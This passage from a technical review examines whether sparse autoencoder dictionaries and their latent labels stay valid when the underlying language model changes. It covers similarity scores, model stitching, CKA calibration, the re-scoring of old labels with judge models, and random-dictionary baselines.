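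4. Compute SVCCA and RSA, then compare the scores with those from randomly re-paired latents.

Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained after filtering. For the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. The remaining latents therefore have a related arrangement in the two models, but the distances between them agree only weakly.

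The base and chat versions of the first Gemma 2B scored even higher, with an SVCCA of 0.84 and an RSA of 0.25, and about half of the pairs survived. Yet Kissane and colleagues found that a frozen dictionary failed by every measure on these same two models. The two studies used different dictionaries and may have used different layers, so the comparison is not exact. Still, it fits the argument from invariance, because each dictionary in the SVCCA comparison was native to its own model and SVCCA allows for a linear map between them, while a frozen dictionary is transferred without such a map.

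Representational similarity scores are weak evidence about individual latents. Lan and colleagues report a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03, so latents can match well one by one while their overall arrangement looks very different. Removing the pairs in which several latents shared a partner raised the SVCCA to 0.35. Beating random pairs is also an easy test, which shows that the matching contains some information, but many individual pairs could still be wrong. For someone who wants to reuse labels, the correlations from the matching step are more useful than the similarity score computed afterward.

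Filtering out latents also affects the scores. In a comparison of two dictionaries for a small story-writing model, removing latents that fired on full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens made no difference. The high scores therefore apply only to the latents that remain after filtering, not to the whole of each dictionary.

Low scores can come from differences between the dictionaries rather than the models. When Lan and colleagues trained two sets of dictionaries on the same Pythia-70M from different random starting points, the SVCCA at matching layers averaged only 0.376. These dictionaries had little training, and the better-trained pair for the story-writing model scored above 0.9. When they compared dictionaries for the real Pythia-70M and a copy with random weights, the scores were very low and only about 1% of pairs survived.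 This suggests that the similarity elsewhere reflects something the models learned, not just the statistics of the text.

Scores for small groups of latents need particular care because the random score can rise as the groups shrink. Lan and colleagues compared latents for particular subjects in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. The 24 pairs for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, against a random score of 0.15, while the 228 pairs for time had an SVCCA of 0.59, against a random score of 0.05. Between two Gemma models, 21 pairs for countries scored 0.39, against a random score of 0.17, but the difference was not statistically significant.

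### When similarity up to a map is the right test

A tester who knows the rotation Q between two models can easily repair the dictionary by replacing the encoder E with EQᵀ. Every latent then gets its old input, because EQᵀQx = Ex. A score that is unaffected by Q is therefore useful for measuring whether such a repair is possible.

The stitching method for moving a dictionary to a larger model relies on the same idea. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used SVCCA only to choose which layer of the larger model to pair with a given layer of the smaller one. They then trained two affine maps:

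down to the small model: y ↦ P↓ y + q↓

up to the large model: x ↦ P↑ x + q↑

The training minimised the error of each map and the error of going up and back down, or down and back up. To use the old dictionary on the large model, one maps an activation down, applies the dictionary and maps the reconstruction up. Because the maps are affine, this is the same as using a new dictionary with the weights

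E′ = E P↓,  b′ = E q↓ + b

D′ = P↑ D,  c′ = P↑ c + q↑

Each latent keeps its index number and can provisionally keep its label, because it fires on a large-model activation exactly when the original latent would fire on the mapped-down version of that activation. The label is therefore only as reliable as the downward map is for that latent.

The table gives results before any further training of the converted dictionaries. Each cell shows the result for the original dictionary on the small model, then for the converted one on the large model.

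| Models | FVU | Loss increase | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.36 → 2.16 | 16 → 16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 → 0.39 | 0.08 → 0.96 | 32 → 32 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.85 | 77.2 → 74.7 |

The fraction of variance unexplained at least doubled in every case, so the converted dictionaries were not ready for use. For Gemma, part of this loss is unavoidable because the converted dictionary can read and write only a 2,304-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional activations, and no affine map can recover the rest. The converted dictionaries worked better as a starting point for training. Fitting the Pythia maps took about 1% as much computation as training a dictionary. Including that computation, training from the converted weights reached about 90% variance explained with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

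A sparse probing experiment by Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the labels. They chose latents and trained probes on Pythia-70M, then applied both unchanged to Pythia-160M. This avoids the usual flaw of choosing new latents for each model. On most of the eight datasets, the original probes did clearly better than random latents, but they did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. Retrained probes on the same latents performed nearly as well as probes on a native dictionary, so the latents for those concepts still carried the information even though the original probes no longer worked.

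An average over the whole map would hide large differences between features. Chen and colleagues used a language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure and different content, then called a latent structural if it fired on every version and semantic if it fired on only some. They compared, between the two models, each latent's estimated contribution to next-token predictions. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

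Steering directions transferred just as unevenly. A German direction mapped from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B made the larger model reply in German to 83% of English prompts, close to the 85% from a native direction. The mapped Greek direction worked on 4% of prompts, compared with 87% for the native one. A single similarity score for the two models could not have predicted both results.

The error of the fitted map is a better guide than CKA for this kind of transfer. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a CKA close to 1 guarantees a good linear map between two models, but a good map can exist without a high CKA because it may stretch some directions more than others. A low CKA is therefore no reason to rule out a converted dictionary.

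### Similar scores and different behaviour

Several studies have tested whether these scores track how networks behave. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found that they could often change CKA easily without substantially changing a model's behaviour. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an extreme case in which two sets of activations start out identical, and moving a single example far enough in one of them brings CKA almost to zero, while the classes remain as easy to separate as before. In a language model, the few tokens with enormous activations could therefore determine the score.

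*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Training with a CKA objective lowered the CKA between models, but their outputs remained very similar. A low CKA after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the model's behaviour has changed, though its activations may well have moved away from the old dictionary.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. A score of 0.8, for example, doesn't indicate how well one network could use the other's activations. The paper found that CKA scores can differ considerably from the results of a direct test in which one network's later layers run on the other's activations.

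Orthogonal Procrustes has a better record. It finds the best rotation between two sets of activations and measures the remaining distance. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) ranked pairs of networks by similarity and by difference in behaviour, and Procrustes did well on most of its tests. The survey also reports that Procrustes generally followed changes in behaviour more closely than CKA did. However, Procrustes removes the rotation before measuring distance, so the toy swap would give a distance of zero. A score that tracks a model's behaviour well can still be a poor guide to whether a frozen dictionary works, because later layers can adapt to a rotation during training while the dictionary stays fixed.

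### Calibration

Raw scores can also be high by chance. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random matrices as the number of entries grows relative to the number of examples. It recommends a corrected version that can range from −1 to 1.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any of these scores. The tester shuffles the order of the tokens in one model, recomputes the score, and repeats this about 200 times. The 95th percentile of the results, with the real score included, gives a threshold τ. For scores with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

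calibrated score = max( (score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

If the raw score is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. When someone reports only the best match among many pairs of layers, the shuffled runs must repeat the whole search, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical chance score.

This correction changed the evidence for the prominent Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some process images and others text. Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models still had a correlation of about 0.85 with capability. They concluded that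 models converge on which items are close together but not on the overall geometry.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute that conclusion. They show that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove the trend, because the chance level of the maximum rises with the effective dimension of the activations. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original direction. It is therefore still open whether models converge in their overall geometry.

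Someone testing a reused dictionary can avoid most of this dispute by comparing the same layer in both models and using plenty of text. The chance level of CKA is roughly the number of entries in each activation vector divided by the number of tokens, or about 0.005 for Gemma-2-2B and 500,000 tokens. A shuffled baseline is also very easy for a fine-tuned model to beat, because the model will almost always resemble its source more than chance predicts. A stricter test would use the differences between training runs as the baseline.

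Calibrating a score does not change which differences it can detect. Shi and colleagues rank similarity tests by strength, from neighbour overlap near the bottom to agreement on every distance between examples at the top. The toy swap passes even the strongest test, because exchanging the French and legal directions leaves every distance the same.

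## Re-scoring the old labels on the new model

Re-scoring tests whether an old label still describes its latent in the new model. A language model is given the label and predicts which passages make the latent fire in the new model. If its predictions are about as accurate as they were for the source model, the label still fits the latent on that kind of text. Reconstruction error, loss recovered, firing counts, activation correlation and similarity scores don't use the text of the labels, so they would stay the same even if every label were replaced with a random word.

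### The procedure

Re-scoring one label of a frozen dictionary takes five steps:

1. Keep the old label word for word.
2. Run a set of texts through the new model and the dictionary, and record where the latent fires.
3. Mix passages on which the latent fires with passages on which it doesn't.
4. Give the label and the shuffled passages to a language model, called the judge, and ask which passages should make the latent fire.
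5. Score the judge's answers, then score the same label on the source model with the same judge and the same texts.

Some labels, like the web development label on the Dart latent, were already poor on the old model, so the change in score between the two models is the result that matters.

If the judge gives only yes-or-no answers about whole passages, one set of answers can score both models, because the judge sees only the label and the text, and neither depends on the model. Scoring the new model then requires only a new record of where the latent fired.

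### Why a new label is a different test

Most label-scoring pipelines write a new label each time they run. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues have a language model describe each latent from passages where it fires, then use that description to predict where else it fires. Running this test on a new model shows whether someone could label its latents now, but not whether the existing labels are true. A latent can score high because it has a clear new meaning, even if its old label is now wrong.

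The table compares the two tests on the toy dictionary, with a judge that always recognises French, legal language and Python. Each score is the average of the share of firing tokens that the judge identifies and the share of non-firing tokens that it rejects. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Change in the new model | Old label, French | Old label, legal | Old label, Python | Newly written labels | Labels now wrong |
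|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | French, legal |
| Rotation | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | legal |
| Broadening | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | legal |
| New direction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Changed effect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| All activations halved | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined | none, but no latent fires |

After the swap, the latent labelled "French" fires only on legal tokens, so the judge identifies none of its firings. The judge correctly rejects the Python tokens but wrongly predicts that the latent will fire on the French ones, so the score is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. In ordinary text, where French is rare, the judge would correctly reject nearly all the non-firing passages, and the score would be close to 0.5. Relabelling the latent "legal language" would raise the score to 1.

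Activation correlation also identifies which labels in this table are wrong, but it can be low for a label that is still correct. In the earlier example, the legal latent close to its threshold had a correlation of −0.05, but its label scores 0.97 on both models. The latent fires only on legal text, and the judge's only errors are on the five legal tokens among the 95 where the latent is inactive.

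A new label is still useful for comparison. If the old label fails on the new model but a newly written one succeeds on the same passages, the latent has probably changed meaning. If both fail, the latent may have become hard to describe.

### Four ways to score a label

Van der Ben and colleagues compare four common scores.

| Score | What the judge does | What the tester computes | Chance level |
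|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | says whether the latent fires on each passage | area under the curve (AUC) | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | says whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label | AUC | 0.5 |
| Simulation | predicts firing strength on a scale from 0 to 10 | correlation with the real strengths | 0 |
| Purity | rates how clearly each passage expresses the label: 0, 1 or 2 | average precision | share of passages that express it |

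Detection works on whole passages, so it can miss a change in the tokens that trigger the latent. If the legal latent used to fire on words such as "statute" and now fires on the commas in the same contracts, the label "legal terms" would keep its detection score. Fuzzing can catch the change because it marks the commas, and the judge should reject them as legal terms.

Simulation also tests activation strength but, like activation correlation, ignores a uniform change of scale. It is defined as making a prediction for every token, but in their printed prompt van der Ben and colleagues ask for one number per text, so their version may be coarser.

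To compute purity, the tester discards passages rated 1 and sorts the rest from strongest to weakest activation. At each passage that expresses the label, the tester computes the share of passages up to that point that express it, then averages these shares. If the sorted passages express the label in the order yes, yes, no, yes, no, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the purity is 0.92. Unrelated passages near the top of the list lower the score, so purity can reveal a latent that has begun to fire strongly on something new.

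### The base-rate trap

SAEBench's label test uses 14 sequences per latent. Two are those on which the latent fires most strongly, two are sampled with probability proportional to firing strength, and ten are random. Karvonen and colleagues define the score as the accuracy of the judge's predictions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes the rule out as

score = (number of correct predictions) / (number of sequences)

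and calls it average precision, but the formula is plain accuracy.

A judge that answers "none fire" gets the ten random sequences right if the latent is rare, and scores 10/14, or 71%. A label that no longer has anything to do with its latent will often produce almost exactly these answers, because the judge finds no passage that fits. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage by giving the firing and non-firing groups equal weight:

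balanced accuracy = (share of firing passages identified + share of non-firing passages rejected) / 2

| Judge's answers | Firing identified | Non-firing rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a good label | 3 of 4 | 9 of 10 | 86% | 0.83 |
| "None fire" | 0 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 71% | 0.50 |
| "All fire" | 4 of 4 | 0 of 10 | 29% | 0.50 |

If the good label became worthless after a transfer, plain accuracy would fall by only 14 percentage points, while balanced accuracy would fall to chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports 0.88 for a partly random dictionary. This is also a plain accuracy, so how far it is from chance depends on the mix of passages.

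Plain accuracy can also shift because a latent's firing rate has changed. SAEBench uses 128-token sequences, so a latent with an independent 1% chance of firing on each token would fire at least once in about 72% of random sequences. A tester therefore has to check the random sequences for firings before counting them as non-firing.

Neuronpedia lists a fuzzing score that uses balanced accuracy. It samples 100 passages on which the latent fires, ten from each of ten bands of firing strength, and 100 on which it is inactive. The larger sample also makes the score less sensitive to individual answers. One answer about a firing passage changes balanced accuracy by 0.005 when there are 100 such passages, compared with 0.125 when there are four.

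For yes-or-no answers, AUC equals balanced accuracy, so detection as van der Ben and colleagues compute it also avoids the trap. No formula can score a latent that never fires on the new model, because there are no firing passages to identify. SAEBench samples only live latents, and an average over those would silently omit every label whose latent had died, so a tester should report those labels separately as lost.

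### Weak firings and old contexts

A test that uses only the strongest firings can miss broadening. Suppose the legal latent fires on 1,000 legal passages with strength 10, and after fine-tuning it also fires on 1,000 recipes with strength 3. The ten strongest passages are all legal, so the old label looks perfect. Van der Ben and colleagues take their firing passages from the top 10, or in one experiment the top 100, so they would miss the recipes. SAEBench draws two samples weighted by strength. Each would be a recipe with probability 3/13, so 59% of the time both would be legal and the test would miss the change. If the test sampled equally from ten bands of strength, about half the firing passages would be recipes, and the judge would fail to identify them from the old label.

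Drawing the non-firing passages from random text can similarly hide a loss. If the legal latent stops firing on contracts but keeps firing on statutes, the passages it fires on in the new model will all be statutes, which fit the label. Contracts are rare in random text, so the non-firing group will contain hardly any. To notice the loss, the tester has to include passages on which the latent fired in the source model.

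Sorting passages by their behaviour in both models covers both problems. In this made-up example, the judge reads 100 passages once.

| Latent fires in | Passages | Judge says the label fits |
|---|---|---|
| both models | 40 | 36 |
| the source model only | 10 | 9 |
| the new model only | 10 | 1 |
| neither | 40 | 2 |

In the source model, the judge identifies 45 of 50 firings and rejects 47 of 50 non-firings, for a balanced accuracy of 0.92. In the new model, it identifies 37 of 50 and rejects 39 of 50, for 0.76.

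The share of firings identified fell from 90% to 74% because of the ten new passages, so the label is now less true of what the latent fires on. The share of non-firings rejected fell from 94% to 78% because of the ten lost passages, which means the latent now misses some text that its label describes. These shares apply only to the sample. To get the rates for ordinary text, a tester has to weight each group by how common it is there.

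### How much label scores vary on an unchanged model

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much label scores change when the model and the dictionary stay the same. They used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with a target of about 250 latents per experiment and Gemini Flash as the judge. They varied four parts of the pipeline:

- the corpus: the Pile, another web collection called C4, Wikipedia or computer code;
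- the draw: five random samples of ten passages from each latent's top 100;
- the explainer that wrote the label: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording of the label: the original and three paraphrases.

They summarise reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The ICC is 1 if each latent keeps its score across conditions, and near 0 if a latent's score in one condition doesn't predict its score in another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues call values under 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then Apertus.

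| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Small differences in wording barely affect detection and simulation scores, but the choice of passages strongly affects every score. The explainer matters less for re-scoring because the old label is already written. Fuzzing scores are unreliable even when a label is only paraphrased, so a change in fuzzing alone is weak evidence that a label has failed.

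The corpus and draw experiments also generated a new label in each condition, which could make the scores vary more than with a fixed label. Results for one Pythia latent suggest that the passages alone cause much of the variation. All five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the latent's simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Its detection score was 0.65 every time.

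Another latent shows why the source model has to be scored on the same corpus as the new model. On the Pile, the explainer labeled this latent as names of bacterial species, often in the context of infection. On code, the same latent in the same model got a label about computer viruses. Someone who tested the bacterial label on a coding model, using only code, could easily mistake this difference between corpora for damage from fine-tuning.

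### Average scores across draws

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that average scores look stable and hide the instability of individual latents. This is true of detection, but their average simulation and purity scores for Pythia and Apertus are not stable when the draw changes.

| Draw | Simulation | Detection | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21, 0.15 | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.27, 0.21 | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.62, 0.61 |
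| 2 | 0.52, 0.46 | 0.63, 0.60 | 0.49, 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.08, 0.09 | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.39, 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.12, −0.13 | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.28 |

If the draws were independent and random, chance would move the average simulation score of the 239 Pythia latents by about 0.02, not 0.6. The two unrelated models' scores also rise and fall together from draw to draw. Something that all latents shared within a draw, perhaps the order of the passages in the prompt, probably caused these shifts. If so, the near-zero ICCs for simulation and purity partly reflect a flaw in the set-up. A tester can guard against such shifts by using the same passages, in the same order, for both models.

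Even with detection, rankings of individual latents were unstable across draws. The reported overlaps imply that the ten best-scoring Pythia latents in one draw shared fewer than one latent, on average, with the ten best in another, compared with about nine across paraphrases. A list of the ten worst labels after a transfer would therefore mean little if it came from a single draw.

### What one score or an average can support

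These figures give a rough idea of how many draws a re-scoring test needs. Let σ be the typical spread of one latent's score across draws. With n independent draws on each model, the spread of the measured change is

σ · √(2/n)

For detection on Pythia, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.056. The ICC is 0.18, so about 82% of the variance is within latents, which gives a within-latent standard deviation of σ ≈ 0.056 × √0.82 ≈ 0.05. The average detection score is 0.62 and chance is 0.50, so a typical label that became worthless would lose about 0.12.

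| What is measured | Spread of the change from noise |
|---|---|
| One latent, one draw | 0.07 |
| One latent, five draws | 0.03 |
| One latent, ten draws | 0.02 |
| Average of 239 latents, one draw | 0.005 |

With one draw, a fall of 0.12 in a label's score is less than twice the noise, too little to conclude that the label has failed, but with ten draws it is more than five times the noise. One draw is enough to measure the average across labels, but the average doesn't reveal which labels failed and changes little if only a few did. If 5% of the labels became worthless, the average would fall by 0.006, about the same as the noise in the average. Scoring both models on the same passages should reduce the noise further, and a test with higher starting scores would leave more room for a fall.

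Testing many latents creates false alarms. If a tester re-scored the 7,144 Gemma latents that Duan counted as active and flagged every drop in score of more than twice the noise, about 160 would be flagged by chance. The flagged latents need to be retested on newly drawn passages, because reusing the passages that flagged them would repeat the same errors.

Some labels can't be tested this way because their latents fire too rarely. Requiring each latent to fire on at least ten passages cut the number of usable Apertus latents by 51%.

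### Studies of transferred dictionaries have not re-scored labels

No published study appears to have re-scored a dictionary's old labels after a change to the model. The closest work tests the dictionary's features but not their labels. Duan compared feature firing in the original and quantized models, and *How Pruning Reshapes Features* judged the reuse of Google's dictionaries by reconstruction error and L0. Gupte and colleagues used several SAEBench tests in their 2025 study of compressed models and their 2026 study of pruning, but not its label test. That test generates new labels, so it would have to be changed to score old ones.

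*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also used old labels to draw conclusions about new models, in this case models fine-tuned to have a known quirk. It applied Google's dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 3 1B to fine-tuned variants, took the labels from Neuronpedia, and used the first label when a latent had several. It then measured how many of the most active or most changed latents were relevant to the quirk. If fine-tuning had changed what some of these latents respond to, their labels could make relevant latents look irrelevant, or the reverse.

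Paulo and colleagues changed only the text, switching from the Pile to RedPajama, another web collection, with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. Many latents fired less, but the active ones were about as interpretable as before. This result doesn't predict what happens when the weights change, and it concerns latents in general rather than any fixed set of old labels.

### Cost of the judge

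SAEBench's label test uses GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 latents and takes about nine minutes per dictionary, including writing the labels. Its test of first-letter latents, which Gupte and colleagues did run, takes 26 minutes plus 33 minutes of setup. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools for labelling latents, put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

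Repeated draws take more time. Van der Ben and colleagues made 23,665 calls to language models for Pythia in 23.7 hours, about 1,000 an hour. At that rate, ten detection draws for each of Duan's 7,144 active latents would take about 71 hours if the calls ran one after another. One draw for every latent, then ten more for the 500 whose scores fell most, would take about 12 hours.

*SAEExplainer* tests a label without asking a judge to grade anything. It has a language model write passages that fit the label, then checks whether they make the latent fire. For a transfer, someone could generate the passages once and run them through every later version of the model. The source model's score is essential for comparison here too, because labels can score low even on the model they were written for. Neuronpedia's default labels for Gemma-2-9B scored only 21% and 28% at two of its layers. The test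 can't detect whether a latent has broadened to fire on other text, because it uses only text that matches the label.

Human annotations can also replace the judge. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match latents in image models to attributes that people have marked, such as a bird's striped belly. They then use pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute to check whether the matched latents switch on and off with it. They tested each dictionary on the model it was trained on. A test of a transferred dictionary would have to keep the matches from the source model, because matching again on the new model would be like writing new labels.

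### Testing what a latent does to the output

A label can pass all of these tests and still be a poor guide to steering. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) points out that scoring labels by how well they predict when a latent fires is entirely correlational. In the toy example of a changed effect, the old label "French" scores 1, but raising the latent no longer makes the model write French.

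*SAEExplainer* also reports an output score. To measure it, a tester amplifies the latent while the model writes, and a judge picks the text that matches the label. Results for Gemma-2-9B suggest that how well a label describes a latent's inputs is partly separate from how well it describes the latent's outputs. At one layer, replacing Neuronpedia's default labels with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the score for predicting inputs from 63% to 71%, but the output score stayed at 63%. At the other layer, the input score rose from 70% to 86% and the output score from 57% to 63%.

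To test a transfer, the tester would choose latents by their old labels and amplify them in both models, in proportion to the size of each model's activations. If the input score holds and the output score falls, the new model's later layers probably use the latent's direction differently. The label is then still good for searching text, but steering the new model requires a new description of what the latent does.

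## Controls and baselines: what a score has to be compared with

No metric for a transferred dictionary has a passing score that applies to every model. Google's dictionaries have a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.011 at one layer of Gemma 3 1B and 0.267 at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. An FVU of 0.10 after a transfer would be about nine times the original value for the Gemma 3 dictionary, but an improvement for the Gemma 2 dictionary. A tester therefore has to compare a score with another score to interpret it, and different comparisons rule out different explanations.

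### Five comparisons

| Compare the score with | How the tester gets it | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| the source model's score | run the same dictionary and text on the source model | how much the new weights changed the score |
| a native dictionary's score | train a dictionary on the new model | how much better another dictionary could do |
| a no-change repeat | run the test again with only the random choices changed | how much of a difference is noise |
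| a matched control model | train or compress the source model by the same amount, without the change of interest | whether that particular change is responsible |
| a random baseline | randomise part of the dictionary or the language model | what score is possible without learned features |

Suppose a frozen dictionary has an FVU of 0.30 on a chat model and 0.20 on the source model, using the same conversations. The new weights have made reconstruction worse. If a dictionary trained on the chat model scores 0.29, training a replacement would gain little. If the result varies by only 0.01 across new samples of conversations, sampling noise doesn't explain the rise. But if the frozen dictionary's FVU also rises to 0.29 on the source model after an equal amount of further training on ordinary web text, the rise isn't specific to chat training.

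Studies of reuse usually make only some of these comparisons. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* used native dictionaries for comparison, and Gupte and colleagues' study of self-consuming training used a matched series trained on human text.

Random baselines also affect how large a loss looks. A tester can subtract the baseline before comparing two models:

share retained = (score on new model − random baseline) / (score on source model − random baseline)

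If probing accuracy falls from 0.72 to 0.69 after transfer and a random dictionary scores 0.64, the transferred dictionary has kept 96% of its original score but only 63% (0.05/0.08) of its advantage over the random one.

### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how well a dictionary can score when training can't change part of it. They made three kinds:

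- a random decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder trains;
- a near-random decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values;
- a random encoder, whose rows stay fixed while the firing thresholds and decoder train.

The table shows results averaged over three seeds (random starting points) for dictionaries of 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. About 160 latents fire on each token. RAVEL, part of SAEBench, tests whether one fact about a city can be edited.

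| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Near-random decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Newly written labels scored 0.88 for the near-random decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary. Half of the test passages made the latent fire, so chance was 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard metrics can't establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

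Their summary that the baselines "match" trained dictionaries is too strong. Across their models and layers, full training scored significantly higher on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on probing accuracy in 21 and on RAVEL in 20. With three seeds per dictionary, a non-significant difference is also weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

A latent's encoder determines when it fires, and the encoder of the near-random decoder dictionary was free to learn, so the label result is weaker evidence about random firing than it seems. The random encoder is the relevant baseline for labels, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Label scores therefore distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones, although some random patterns are easy to describe.

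Training could also change the near-random directions, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a new component 0.6 times its own length. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has almost no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any latent's starting direction. That rules out close alignment, but a latent can respond to a feature without being closely aligned with it. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691, while the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681.

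An experiment on artificial activations avoids this difficulty because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features, some much more common than others, into vectors with 100 entries. Four dictionary designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. This is direct evidence that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when most of its latents are wrong. They describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

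### Dictionaries for untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some models were fully trained, some had their weights from before training, and some had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

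They wrote labels for 100 latents per dictionary and scored them by fuzzing. The trained and random models had similar label scores in many settings, especially among the larger models, and broadly similar reconstruction scores. As a noise control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word never produced the same input twice. Label scores then fell almost to chance.

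Loss recovered was no use for this comparison. A random model predicts text very badly whether or not the dictionary's reconstructions replace its activations.

A likely reason for the high label scores is that a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time. A dictionary can then learn one latent per word, and "fires on this word" is an easy label to write and test. A commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, an online discussion of the paper, made this argument and noted that all the paper's sampled latents from random models were of this kind. In 2023, Anthropic researchers tried a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-word latents, but couldn't make much sense of the others.

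Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activations across tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

Here p(t) is token t's share of the latent's total activation in its strongest passages. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. Entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy doesn't prove that a latent represents an abstract concept.

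These results give reason to doubt that well-scoring labels show a model has learned the features they describe. In particular, a native dictionary with good labels doesn't show that a heavily pruned model still represents what it used to. A good score is still evidence that the label itself is correct. If a latent in a random network fires only on "nature", the label "the word nature" is correct. Re-scoring old labels therefore remains a valid way to test whether they are correct.

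Single-word latents probably survive most changes to a model, because the new model still has to distinguish words. They could keep the average over labels high even if labels for abstract concepts fail. A tester can check for this by reporting scores for low-entropy and high-entropy latents separately.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

A native dictionary is a good comparison for reconstruction but a poor one for individual latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same model and text, in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each latent with one in the other dictionary to maximise total cosine similarity, once using encoder rows and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if the latent had the same match in both pairings and both cosines were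 at least 0.7.

Dictionaries with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. In a comparison of nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries.

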